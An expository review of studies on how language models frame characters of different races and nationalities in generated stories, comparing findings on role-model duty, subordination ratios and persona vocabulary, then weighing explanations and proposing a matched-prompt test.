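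The duty to be a role model does appear in a story from GPT-4, a model Clervilsson and Guo used only for exploratory trials. Its hero, Robenson Pierre, returns to his village wiser and shares what he has learned. The children adore him, and he becomes "an example for everyone who believes in the power of courage and curiosity". GPT-4's French hero, Clément Marie, begins "a journey to discover who he truly is". The contrast between the two heroes resembles the one in the Brazilian studies, but one prompt asked only for a story about Robenson Pierre, while the other stated that Clément was French.

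Clervilsson and Guo do not report how many stories the main comparison includes, although an earlier attempt used 100. Because Mistral both wrote the stories and chose the adjectives, its associations could have influenced the results twice. The prompts also name nationalities, not races, so the French characters are not necessarily white.

### Sacrifice and plans in South Africa

The South African study by McKenna and Tshuma comes closer to a comparison by race. Of its twelve names, five are Black African, three are Afrikaner, one is South African Indian, and three are English-sounding or ambiguous. Each name has eight stories, so 40 of the 96 stories are about characters with Black African names and 24 are about characters with Afrikaner names.

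In the opening about the school-leaving certificate, the character "can't wait to share the good news" with the family, so every story that uses this opening includes a family, whatever the character's race.

The characters with Black African names usually live in townships or on the edges of cities, where money is short, and their families' sacrifices tend to drive their stories.

In the extracts that McKenna and Tshuma published, no Black character has to set an example for other Black people. A character can be indebted for a family's sacrifice, but perhaps only to a mother or grandmother. The extracts rarely present relatives as representing Black people as a whole, so the stories are better described as being about hardship and family obligation than about a duty to be a role model.

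Two ChatGPT stories are useful to compare because both are about men. In one, Mthokozisi has a notebook of daunting goals. In the other, Jacobus, who has an Afrikaner name, lies in bed and imagines working on solar projects in five years and running his own company in ten. Both men have private ambitions, which is a sign of individual framing, but only Jacobus seems to take his future for granted.

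Gender complicates other comparisons, such as the one between Grok's characters Nompilo, a Black woman, and Schalk, a white man with a full bursary to study engineering. In nearly all the stories, whatever the characters' race, fathers hide their feelings while mothers cry and embrace their children. But in stories about Black men, the father is often dead or missing, a racial difference that gender alone wouldn't explain.

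The openings may also exaggerate the contrast. Nompilo's story seems to continue the opening about getting out of bed, while Schalk's seems to continue the one about the school-leaving certificate, which naturally leads to thoughts of university. McKenna and Tshuma say the patterns were consistent across the collection, but they publish no counts that would let a reader compare stories with the same opening.

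### Mentoring in simulated interviews

Giving back to the community is a clearer theme in the simulated interviews from the end of the previous section. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy asked GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 to speak as an African American man or woman from a particular city. They asked for a life story of 4,000 to 5,000 words, like one a speaker might tell a visiting linguist.

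Each model produced 1,000 of these interviews, which are not fiction in the usual sense. The researchers mainly studied grammar, but they also read ten interviews from each model, or 1%, to get a sense of the themes.

This small sample contains several kinds of framing. The GPT-written speaker who mentors young Black girls feels "a strong pull towards giving back", which fits a duty to be a role model. A Llama-written speaker is "proud of our history, our traditions, our people", which is collective framing but gives the speaker no task. Other speakers grow up with one parent among gangs and drug dealers, or escape through basketball or the army. These are stereotypes about hardship, and the escape is often a personal achievement.

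The form of the text may matter as much as the speaker's race, since a life story gives a speaker more reason than a tweet does to explain what she has done for others. The same models also wrote tweets in African American English about everyday topics such as music, sport and friends. Dunlap and McCoy read 250 from each model and found the subject matter generally unproblematic. They also had recordings of 272 interviews with real speakers, but they compared grammar and emotional tone, not themes, so their results don't show whether the models mention mentoring more often than real people do.

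### Characters who receive help

In the studies so far, the prompt determines who the main character is. In *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues left that choice to the model. They collected 500,000 texts from five models available in 2023: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Each prompt asked for a story of up to 100 words about Americans at school, at work or in a close relationship, without mentioning race.

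Half of the prompts described a situation without a difference in power, such as a student who excels in science. The other half gave one character power over another or a duty to help, such as a star student mentoring a struggling one. The researchers estimated race from first names, using Florida voter records in which about 27 million people had stated their race. For example, 72.3% of the people named Maria in these records are Latina, so each character named Maria adds 0.723 to the count of Latino characters.

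They then calculated a subordination ratio for each group:

Subordination ratio = P(group | subordinate role) ÷ P(group | dominant role)

If a group made up 20% of the struggling students and 5% of the star students, its ratio would be 4. A ratio of 1 would mean it made up the same share of both.

Counts for individual names show the pattern more directly. The researchers list the most common woman's name and man's name strongly associated with each race, and the table gives their totals for all five models.

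| Name | Main racial association | Star student | Struggling student | Dominant at work | Subordinate at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White | 10,925 | 5,939 | 6,822 | 5,193 |
| John | White | 5,239 | 3,005 | 9,659 | 2,872 |
| Maria | Latina | 364 | 13,580 | 333 | 4,087 |
| Juan | Latino | 12 | 2,213 | 0 | 186 |
| Amari | Black | 1,251 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Jamal | Black | 40 | 211 | 1 | 154 |
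| Priya | Asian | 52 | 21 | 0 | 490 |
| Hiroshi | Asian | 0 | 36 | 0 | 5 |
| Amira | Middle Eastern | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern | 0 | 134 | 0 | 46 |

Amari and Priya are exceptions in the classroom, and only PaLM 2 wrote the stories in which they are star students. The prompt required every star student to mentor another pupil, so Amari's mentoring is not evidence that the model frames Black girls as role models.

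Some of the ratios are enormous because very few characters from a group are given the dominant role. Shieh and colleagues report that Claude cast a character called Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. Two more star students called Juan would have cut the ratio from 1,380 to 460, so the direction of the imbalance is much more certain than its size.

The stereotype of needing help is almost the opposite of role-model duty. In one of Claude's stories, a jobless father called Jamal struggles to feed his children until Sara, a social worker, finds them food and arranges a payment plan. She says, "Helping people is my calling." Sara's generosity comes from her own character, and nobody expects Jamal to inspire anyone.

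In other stories, a character's difficulties stem from their national origin. Priya, who has come from India, has to adjust to American work culture, and Ahmed, from Cairo, struggles with English and engineering. Shieh and colleagues call this the stereotype of the "perpetual foreigner". The framing is partly collective, because the character's problems are presented as those of a national group, but nobody looks up to Priya or Ahmed as an example.

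These findings are compatible with the Brazilian ones. When a user asks for a story about a Black woman, the model may give her a duty to inspire others. When the user doesn't mention race, the same model may choose a white heroine and put a Black character in a supporting role. In the stories without a power difference, white characters made up 71.0% to 84.1% of the total, depending on the model and setting.

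### Nationality and the choice of helper

Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) later studied nationality in the same 500,000 stories in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*. They found 9,710 stories in which a character had a nationality other than American. In stories with unequal roles, such characters were subordinate 8,919 times and dominant 145 times, a ratio of about 61.5 to 1.

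The researchers also grouped countries by the roles their characters play. In the group that includes India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine, 59.3% of the characters are new employees mentored by an American software developer. In another group, which includes Haiti, Nigeria, Kenya and Guatemala, 57.5% are patients of an American doctor. Characters from countries such as France, Japan and Brazil are usually friends or romantic partners.

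To measure how varied these parts are, the researchers used entropy:

H = −Σ p(r) × log₂ p(r)

Here p(r) is the share of a group's characters who play role r, out of 150 possible roles. A group whose characters are spread evenly over n roles has an entropy of log₂ n. The India group's entropy is 2.75, equivalent to about seven equally common roles, and the France group's is 4.27, equivalent to about 19. The highest entropy is 4.66, equivalent to about 25 roles, for a group that includes Mexico and China, so Western countries do not always have the most varied roles.

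The word "American" in the prompt may have encouraged the models to make Americans the helpers. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 292,500 new stories from GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. They put a person from each of 195 countries in the dominant role of the 50 prompts with unequal roles, and generated 30 stories for each combination. Only 172 of the stories contained a subordinate character from another country.

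In one of the new stories, Amira, a Libyan woman, sells her family's olive grove to pay for a friend's medical studies abroad. At the end, her sacrifice brings hope for "a better tomorrow" as well as for the friend. "A better tomorrow" may refer to a wider community, but Amira acts mainly out of friendship. In another story, a Canadian student called Emma learns that "true success is lifting others along the way". Both prompts required the heroine to help someone, so neither story shows that the model assigns this duty by nationality.

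The stories differed more clearly in their settings. Nguyen and colleagues compared the wording of stories for 135 mostly African, Asian and Latin American countries, which they call the Global Majority, with that of stories for all other countries. Phrases such as "bustling market", "mango tree" and "eyes sparkling" were distinctive of the Global Majority stories, while "final exam" and "coffee breaks" were distinctive of the others. These are stereotypes about places and appearance, and they don't show whether a character represents a group.

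### Heroes who revive their towns

Community themes are also common in stories about nationalities that readers may think of as mainly white. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential American story", with the nationality changed for each country or territory.

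Most of the American stories have the same plot. A woman comes back to her small hometown after stressful years in a big city and learns that the community is losing its history, its people or its old buildings. She organises a festival or something similar, the townspeople recover pride in their heritage, and she decides to stay. In many Norwegian stories, a heroine called Freya or Astrid meets a forest spirit and then rallies her village against developers or bad weather. In a Ghanaian story, the protagonist teaches traditional dances to young people absorbed in their smartphones.

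GPT-4o-mini has American and Norwegian characters serve their communities too, so the Ghanaian stories alone could give the false impression that it gives this role only to African characters. White heroines in the Brazilian studies move to small towns to find themselves, but GPT-4o-mini's American heroine makes a similar move and ends up saving the town.

The prompt probably explains part of this. Asking for an "American story" invites themes of national heritage, while asking for a story about a white woman does not, and the American heroines need not be white. They also act on behalf of a town rather than a race. The woman who stays often becomes an artist or writer, so her story combines service to a community with a private choice about how to live.

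The Palestinian and Israeli stories differ more. Palestinian characters "stand together", "stand firm" and "stand in solidarity". In one story, soldiers force a village into a refugee camp, and the heroine, Amina, organises protest meetings. She and a friend become "beacons of hope for their community", which is close to a duty to be role models. Most of the Israeli heroes either have one Jewish and one Arab parent or befriend an Arab neighbour. Their opponents are masked individuals or a property developer, so Rettberg and Wigers describe the conflict as individualised.

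The contrast is incomplete even here, because many of the Israeli heroes also organise festivals or community artworks. The researchers do not count how many characters in either set become an example to others. Rettberg, who did most of the close reading, found the same material recurring after about ten stories from a country.

### Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern and Indigenous characters

Most of the evidence on Asian characters concerns people from India, and it suggests that they are cast as foreign employees who need a mentor. Some of the Indian stories in Rettberg and Wigers's collection focus more on an individual, with a protagonist who wants to leave the village for an education, though in many of these the protagonist comes back. McKenna and Tshuma included one South African Indian character, Trevino Naidoo, but do not discuss his eight stories. There is even less evidence on East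 Asian characters.

*TALES* (2025) is a much larger study of Indian stories, but it examines cultural misrepresentation rather than collective or individual framing. Its 108 annotators, from 71 places in India, reviewed stories by six models in English and 13 Indian languages. One prompt describes a teenager who feels cut off from "their cultural roots" until they do a school project about a hero from their culture. Another describes a conflict between a traditional value and a personal desire. Because these prompts already contain collective themes, the stories can't show whether a model would have added them unasked.

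Latino characters appear mainly as struggling students, patients and new arrivals. None of these studies quotes a Latino character who has to inspire other Latinos, but none was designed to find one. Most of the stories are also no longer than 100 words, which leaves little room for a character's wider significance. The same is largely true of Middle Eastern characters outside the Palestinian stories.

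The evidence about Indigenous characters is sparse but more relevant. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) examined 47 generated stories that mention Native Americans. More than 75% treat them as historical objects of study, which leaves at most 11 stories about living people. In one story by ChatGPT 4, a student called Ben wins a full scholarship to Harvard, "inspiring many back home to break barriers". This is a clear case of role-model duty applied to a male character. But it is a single example, and the study's main concern is that such characters hardly appear.

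Shieh and colleagues found another kind of collective framing. In 18 of the 19 stories that put a Native American character in the dominant role, the character teaches a traditional hobby. Dale, for example, shows his friend Jon from New York how to make dreamcatchers and tells him about his ancestors. Dale's skill belongs to his people, and he represents them to an outsider, but he doesn't have to set an example for other Native Americans as a role model would. Of the 13 stories that mention Inuit people, 12 are about a sick patient.

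### Men, women and class

Robenson Pierre and Ben show that models can also write men as role models. But the only study in this group that directly compares Black and white characters by this measure covers only women. McKenna and Tshuma have stories about both Black and Afrikaner men, but only 16 are about characters with clearly male Black African names. Dunlap and McCoy include men and women in their simulated interviews but do not report the themes separately by gender.

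In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, minority characters of both sexes tend to be portrayed as needing help. The researchers calculated median subordination ratios for men and women from four minority groups across the models and settings. Minority characters were more often subordinate in 104 of 120 cases (87%), compared with 1 of 30 for white characters. Among white characters, women were especially dominant in school stories and men in work stories, so gender comparisons also depend on the setting.

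Children's stories provide a larger test of gender. *BIASEDTALES-ML* contains 349,920 bedtime stories in eight languages from three small open models. Each prompt gives the parent's nationality, religion, class and role, and says whether the story is for a boy, a girl or simply a child. Another model extracted adjectives, settings and cultural references from the stories. The researchers compared how often different kinds of words occurred in stories for boys and girls:

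Score = ln(share in stories for boys ÷ share in stories for girls)

Communal words describe warmth and concern for others. If they made up 4% of the descriptions for boys and 8% for girls, the score would be ln(0.5), or about −0.69. In the two larger models, these words were more common in girls' stories in every language tested. The smallest model showed little difference, which the researchers attribute to its limited vocabulary. Communal words can describe an individual trait, so the result doesn't establish collective framing, but it is another reason to compare characters of the same gender.

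*BIASEDTALES-ML* uses prompts covering 27 nationalities, but its main results concern gender and class. For nationality, it cites earlier work by Rooein and colleagues, who found that stories about non-Western children emphasised traditional themes more than modern ones. Tradition can lead to collective framing, but a child in a traditional setting may still pursue a private goal. The extracted words don't record what a character owes to other people, so the stories would have to be reread to find whether characters have a duty to be role models.

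Class could also account for some of the apparent differences between racial or national groups. In the stories by Qwen 3, one of the two larger models, "diligent" and "market" were typical of working-class families, and "creative" and "garden" of wealthy ones. Mistral's stories had a similar contrast between hardworking Haitians and thoughtful French characters. If Mistral writes Haitian characters as poor by default, some of that difference may come from poverty. Clervilsson and Guo's prompts did not specify wealth, so their results can't separate the effect of class from that of race or nationality. A follow-up study could do so by asking for stories about poor French characters and rich Haitian ones.

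## Does the pattern come from human writing, the prompt or the training?

There are four main explanations for why a model might write a story like Ruth's about a Black woman and one like Helen's about a white woman. Each predicts something that researchers can check.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Copying: models reproduce a pattern in published writing | Human authors frame Black heroines collectively about as often as models do, and a model trained on different books writes differently |
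| The prompt: a request that names only a character's race invites a story about race | Collective framing fades when the prompt also gives a job, an age or a marriage |
| Agreeable training: developers train models to avoid offence, which turns negative stereotypes into flattering ones | The same model writes harsher stories about Black characters before this training and more admiring ones after it |
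| Typicality: models favour the most typical continuation and lose variety | Generated stories about any group resemble one another more than human stories do |

All four could be true at once, and typicality could exaggerate a difference that has another cause. Suppose that human authors frame 60% of Black heroines and 30% of white heroines collectively. A model that copied them exactly would have the same gap of 30 percentage points. A model that leans towards the commoner plot might instead cube each probability and rescale it:

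P′ = p³ ÷ (p³ + (1 − p)³)

This turns 60% into 77% and 30% into 7%, so the gap grows from 30 points to 70. If the human rates were 90% and 60%, the same formula would give 99.9% and 77%, and the gap would shrink from 30 points to about 23. If human authors treated both groups alike, the model would too. Typicality therefore can't explain the original difference, which must come from one of the other explanations.

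### Real people and their artificial counterparts

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared personas (descriptions of imagined people) with real people's descriptions of themselves. They asked 141 people in the United States six questions each about their personality, average day, hopes, values and skills. Removing 15 people whose answers looked AI-written left 756 self-descriptions by 126 people. The Black, Native American, Asian, Hispanic and white groups had 21 to 28 members each, and the other six people were multiracial or chose another category.

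Three models then played each of the 126 people at four levels of detail in the prompt: race only; race and age; race, age and gender; and a full profile with occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas (126 × 3 × 4), each of which answered the same six questions.

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, all of which now have successors. The introduction to their preprint lists Claude instead of Gemini, but the preprint's abstract and results and the published version all name Gemini, so the team did not test Claude.

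To find racially coded words, the researchers used log-odds, a statistic that identifies the words that best distinguish one group's texts from another's. Compared with white personas, Black personas stood out for "community", "resilience", "justice" and "uplift", Native American ones for "ancestor", "elders" and "wisdom", Asian ones for "immigrant", "expectations" and "kimchi", and Hispanic ones for "roots" and "abuela" (grandmother). White personas stood out for "hiking", "town", "husband" and "honesty". In the human answers, the words that distinguished Black participants included "analytical", "career", "friends" and "tech".

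"Ancestor" and "uplift" suggest collective framing because they connect a person to a people, while "kimchi" only suggests a stereotype about food. "Community" is harder to interpret because the models seem to use it often for every group, and even more for Black personas. When the researchers ranked the most prominent words for each group without using white personas as the reference, "community" was in the top 15 for every group of generated personas, including white ones, but not for any group of real people.

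### A cheerful tone for everyone

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also scored the tone of the texts from −1 to +1. Their preprint gives these averages from the language model RoBERTa.

| Group | Generated | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Black | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Native American | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| White | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Multiracial or other | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
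| Asian | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this "benevolent bias", in which praise for strength through struggle hides a stereotype. They emphasise the large difference in tone between the generated Hispanic personas and what Hispanic participants wrote. This difference is 0.15 larger than the one for white personas, and 0.11 of that is because the 21 Hispanic participants wrote less positively than the 23 white participants. The generated personas are about equally cheerful across all groups, with white ones in the middle.

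The scores therefore fit the idea that training makes models agreeable in general, but they are weak evidence that it makes models flatter minority groups in particular. Because the team tested only finished models, the scores also can't show that a negative stereotype came first.

### What an occupation changed

If the prompt were the whole explanation, adding an occupation and other details should have given the models something else to write about. The preprint lists the ten most distinctive words for each group at each level of detail. This is a selection:

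| Group | Race only | Full profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | resilience, strength, justice, community | resilience, hustle, grinding, community |
| Native American | ancestors, traditions, stories, earth | ancestor, traditions, elders, community |
| Asian | heritage, balancing, navigating, worlds | parent, firstgen, students, physicians |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, arroz, proud | abuela, Mexico, roots, vibrant |
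| White | honesty, midwest, hiking, town | husband, bakery, clients, director |

White personas changed the most when the models had a full profile, and were then set apart by words about jobs and marriage. Asian personas gained some words about work, while Black, Native American and Hispanic personas were still set apart mainly by words about heritage, family and struggle. The researchers conclude that race remains the main theme even when the models have much more information about a person. The word lists only partly support this, because they rank words without showing how often each one occurs, so "resilience" could have become half as common and still stayed in the top ten.

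One participant, a Black woman in her early fifties, manages engineering projects and has never married. Her own answer, quoted in the preprint, mentions her five children, her poor immune system and her voluntary work helping young people find their "dream jobs", but not her race. Given only her race, GPT-4o wrote of "community, resilience, and pride" and of bringing Black history into a classroom. Given her full profile, it wrote about engineering, but it also named resilience as a defining trait and described often being the only woman and person of colour in the room.

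The occupation did change the content, replacing the ancestors and gospel music with a career. Helping young people also appears in the participant's own account, so the models didn't invent it. But she presents it as a personal passion and doesn't connect it to a duty to other Black people.

The instructions may have strengthened the contrast. The models' prompt, which the preprint reproduces, included the line "Your post must reflect your persona strongly." The survey gave participants no such instruction. A model given only a persona's race can hardly follow that instruction without writing about race. This matters less for the full profile, which the model could have reflected by writing about engineering.

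### Variety within each group

To measure variety, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues turned every answer into an embedding and averaged the distance between all pairs of answers:

Diversity = average of (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

Here cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) is close to 1 if two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. For a large collection, this average can't go much above 1, yet the published scores reach 1.97. The researchers probably doubled the scores, as they do in the formula for another of their measures. The scores are still useful for comparing groups.

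| Group | Human | Generated from race only |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.917 | 1.684 |
| Black | 1.878 | 1.388 |
| Hispanic | 1.974 | 1.190 |
| Asian | 1.857 | 1.110 |
| Native American | 1.905 | 1.101 |

Real people varied about equally in all five groups. The models produced less variety than people did for every group, but the loss was 12% for white personas and 42% for Native American ones. A general bias toward typical answers predicts a loss in every group but doesn't explain why it was so unequal. One possibility is that "white" suggests little about a character's life because it is the unmarked identity, whereas "Native American" immediately suggests land and elders.

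Adding details to the prompt increased variety. For all groups combined, the score rose from 1.621 with race only to 1.713 with a full profile, closing about a third of the gap with the human score of 1.910. Some of this rise was inevitable because all 28 Black participants had the same race-only prompt for each question, while the full profiles gave most of them different prompts. The published scores for each race cover only the race-only prompts, so they don't show whether adding an occupation made the racial differences smaller.

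### Why self-descriptions are an imperfect baseline

Human authors might write more about ancestry and inspiration in a short story than they would in a survey, whatever the heroine's race. People who describe an average day have little reason to mention their ancestors, and the participants in this study had just selected their race on a form, so they may have felt no need to repeat it. A storyteller has to introduce an unfamiliar character, give her a past and make something important happen to her.

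The survey also asked for at least 500 words per answer but was meant to take no more than 30 minutes. Six answers of that length would require writing 100 words a minute, so many participants probably rushed or wrote less than asked. This may partly explain their plain vocabulary.

A better baseline would be short stories by human authors given the same prompt as the models. Without one, the study can show that models don't write the way people write about themselves, but not whether they copy how people write about fictional characters.

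### An early comparison with human fiction

In *Experimental narratives*, Beguš (2023) gave people and models the same request, which did not mention race. In 2019, 250 American crowdworkers continued a story in which a human falls in love with an artificial human. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 80 continuations of the same openings. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but two of its results are relevant to the explanations.

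Neither model's stories mentioned race. Beguš then asked GPT-4 about the characters' backgrounds. Its reply made one heroine, Isla, half Irish to suit her artistic and passionate spirit, and half African, which it linked to her "strong resilience in the face of societal judgement". Nothing in the finished plot had required African heritage. This is a single reply, but it suggests that a prompt about race can bring out a stereotype without being its source.

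Beguš also found that a quarter of GPT-4's stories featured a same-sex relationship, compared with 7.3% of the crowdworkers' stories and none of GPT-3.5's. She infers that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be more egalitarian. If so, a developer's training can move stories away from what people typically write, as the agreeable-training explanation requires. The crowdworkers rarely mentioned race either, so the comparison can't show whether people would frame a Black heroine as the models do.

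### A general taste for community and stability

"Community" is prominent in personas of every race, and plots show a similar emphasis. The American stories that Rettberg and Wigers generated are about saving a town, and this plot recurs, with local details, across their whole collection. The most common words in the collection include "heart", "spirit", "village" and "share". Romance is almost absent, serious conflict stays in the background, and little changes by the end.

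A community ending alone is therefore poor evidence of racial asymmetry. If GPT-4o-mini ends nine in ten of all its stories with a festival, a festival in a story about a Black woman doesn't show that her race influenced the ending. Researchers would need to find that such endings are more common for Black characters than for white ones, or that the Black characters act for a racial group and not just for a town.

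Rettberg and Wigers consider commercial fiction as one of several possible sources of the shared plot. They cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 films from Hallmark, an American television company known for sentimental romances. In 40% of the films, the protagonist returns to the small town where she grew up. The model may have learned this plot from summaries, scripts and self-published novels and applied it everywhere. The plot doesn't resemble the best-known Norwegian folktales, in which the hero Askeladden leaves home, wins a princess by cunning and doesn't return.

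The pattern may also arise because companies filter violent and otherwise objectionable material out of the training text and later train the model to refuse requests for it. The model may then write about characters organising a festival instead of fighting. Rettberg and Wigers think this filtering and the model's tendency to average its sources probably both contribute, and they leave open whether their own prompt caused some of the similarity. They can't separate these causes because their stories all come from one finished model.

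### Do models copy the books they learn from?

The most direct way to test whether models copy the pattern from human writing is to change the books they are trained on. For *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues collected 593 popular novels, mostly bestsellers, from 1950 to 2019. They fine-tuned three models (continued their training) on the novels of one decade at a time. Each version completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times each, and GPT-4 classified the answers.

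In the versions of Llama 3 trained on novels from the 1950s, 8% of the chief executives were women, compared with 22% in those trained on novels from the 2010s. Each figure is based on 50 answers, so the number of women rose from 4 to 11. Chance could account for part of that rise, but the researchers report similar trends in the other two models. Since only the books differed between versions, this is good evidence that fiction can influence what a model writes.

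The evidence is weaker for race, which varied least of the four characteristics the researchers studied. In the version of Llama 3 trained on 1950s novels, 28% of the mathematicians were Black and 20% were white. This is hard to explain as copying, because bestsellers of the 1950s are unlikely to have contained more Black mathematicians than white ones. A more plausible explanation is that half of the answers fell into none of the three racial categories the researchers report, and many of those characters may have been white by default. The experiment also tested who fills a role, not whether the character represents a group.

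If models copy human writing, it also matters whose writing they copy. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, note that training text is seldom linked to its author's identity. A model may therefore have trouble separating what Black women write from what other people write about them. Outsiders may be more inclined to treat one Black woman as representative of all, but this is a guess, and none of these studies tested it. Rettberg and Wigers also cite Chang and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 has more knowledge of popular novels by white American authors than of novels by Black American authors. A model that copies human writing could therefore use collective framing even if Black novelists rarely do.

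But models don't always write what is common in their training text. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in just over half, and a character called Elias was in about a quarter. Per million words, "Elias" was about 900 times as common in the stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

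The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source there. The 11 words were rare in the web text, and only 3.8% of the stories used in later training contained any of them. The frequency of lighthouses in human fiction therefore doesn't explain why they are so common in AI-generated stories.

The same may be true of inherited strength and girls who watch. Hamilton and Mimno did not study race, but their method would work for it. Two models used the phrase "not just for herself" about Black heroines, and researchers could count phrases like it in novels, in web text and in the data for later training. If such phrases are as rare in novels as lighthouses are, simple copying would be a poor explanation.

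### Before and after training for better answers

A chatbot starts as a base model, which is trained to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and next on preferences, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. Some add a stage that rewards answers a program can check. Any effect of training the model to be agreeable would appear after the base model stage, so comparing models from different stages should reveal it.

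Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, made this comparison for fiction in general. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* and 330 from two less literary collections, cut each one off partway, and had four successive versions of OLMo 32B continue it. A program then labelled the main emotion in each sentence. These are the approximate results for the *New Yorker* stories:

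| Share of sentences | Human author | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote far more conflict than the human authors, and the final model wrote far less. This fits one part of the agreeable-training explanation, that training removes unpleasantness. But neutral narration replaced most of the missing conflict, and warmth stayed fairly stable after the stage that used example answers, so preference training doesn't seem to have replaced hostility with affection. Li and colleagues did not measure whether it replaces contempt for a racial group with admiration.

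They also found that training greatly reduced stylistic variety. Across stories, the base model's style varied about six times as much as the human authors'. This fell to 0.84 times after training on example answers and to about half after preference training, with little further change in the final stage. In smaller checks on models from three other families, emotional intensity fell in the same way, but the loss of stylistic variety was less consistent.

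The first step of the comparison is flawed because the base model received only the beginning of the story, while the later versions were also told to continue it. Part of the change between the base model and the next version could therefore come from the prompt. The step to preference training doesn't have this problem, because both versions had the same instruction. Li and colleagues also caution that their results show at which stage the change happened, but not which data or rewards caused it.

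These results help with the argument by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson that training leads models to flatten groups, making their members seem more alike than they are. It would be natural to blame text prediction itself, but a model that only predicts text has no reason to ignore less common continuations. Its training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next:

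Average penalty = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

Here p is how often each word follows and q is the model's prediction. If "grandmother" follows 60% of the time and "boss" 40%, a model that predicts those rates preserves the variety and has the lowest possible average penalty, 0.67. A model that gives "grandmother" 99% and "boss" 1% has an average penalty of 1.85.

In practice, models aren't perfect predictors. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that their output can vary too little or too much, depending on the model and the data, and that training on examples can correct either problem. It contrasts this with preference training, which earlier research had shown to reduce variety. People comparing two answers may consistently prefer the more familiar one, and a model trained on those preferences could learn to give little else. A common plot about Black women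 would then become nearly the only one the model writes.

### Separating the explanations

The prompt alone can't explain the pattern. Requests for stories about a white woman and a Black woman both name the character's race, but the white woman's stories feature small towns and watercolours where the Black woman's feature ancestors. The difference must come from associations the model already has. The prompt can still determine how strongly those associations appear, and the persona study suggests that including an occupation in the prompt weakens them somewhat.

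Copying and typicality are harder to separate because both predict that a plot common in human fiction will be common in generated fiction. They differ only on whether the model exaggerates how common the plot is. To measure any exaggeration, researchers would need the rate of collective framing in comparable human stories about Black and white women, which none of these studies provides.

Agreeable training and typicality are also hard to tell apart in a finished chatbot, because preference training may both soften a model's stories and reduce their variety. To separate them, researchers could give each public OLMo version the opening lines of a story about a baker, changing only her race, and score the continuations. If the base model already gave Black bakers a duty to their people more often than it did white bakers, the later training could not have created the asymmetry. If the base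 model gave Black bakers hardship and contempt, and the admiration appeared only in later versions, that would support agreeable training. If the base model wrote many different plots for Black bakers, including Ruth's, and later versions wrote mainly Ruth's, the main cause would be the loss of variety.

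## How should a test for collective framing be set up?

Researchers can combine methods from several studies to supply the missing rates. The test in this section measures only how much more often stories give a character a duty to be a role model when the prompt says "a Black woman" instead of "a white woman".

Researchers should choose their main question before they generate any stories. If they compare 20 independent features at the usual 5% threshold and none truly differs, they still have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" difference.

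### Matched prompts

Matched prompts are identical except for the racial cue:

> Write a 500-word story about a Black woman who opens a bakery in Leeds.
>
> Write a 500-word story about a white woman who opens a bakery in Leeds.

*Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, the November 2026 study of older characters, used prompts such as "Generate a 500 word story about online banking for an older adult." Its researchers acknowledge that a model could take "for an older adult" to describe the reader. Asking for a story "about an older adult" avoids this ambiguity.

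Other instructions in a prompt can hide a racial difference in framing. The prompts in *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) are useful examples because they vary the character's job and setting without naming a race. But one asks for "family or community ties", which would give every character a community. Another tells the model to stay focused on one protagonist and use no more than 120 words, which leaves little room for anyone to follow the protagonist's lead.

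The prompt names a city because racial terms also suggest places. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found neurons, small computing units, in language models that respond to mentions of race. The words linked to the neurons for white people included "England", "France" and "Europe", while those for Black people included "Africa", "Kenya" and "Nigeria". Without a city, the test might compare a Nigerian village with an English town. However, most users don't name a city, so the change of setting is part of what they get. Running the prompts with and without a city would show how much of the gap depends on the setting.

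### Racial terms and names

A racial term is an unmistakable cue, but it may prompt a model to write about race. A name is subtler, but it also carries other information, such as social class, as Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. According to *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a bias test that avoids names, people don't always perceive a name as the researcher intends, and its associations vary between cultures and over time.

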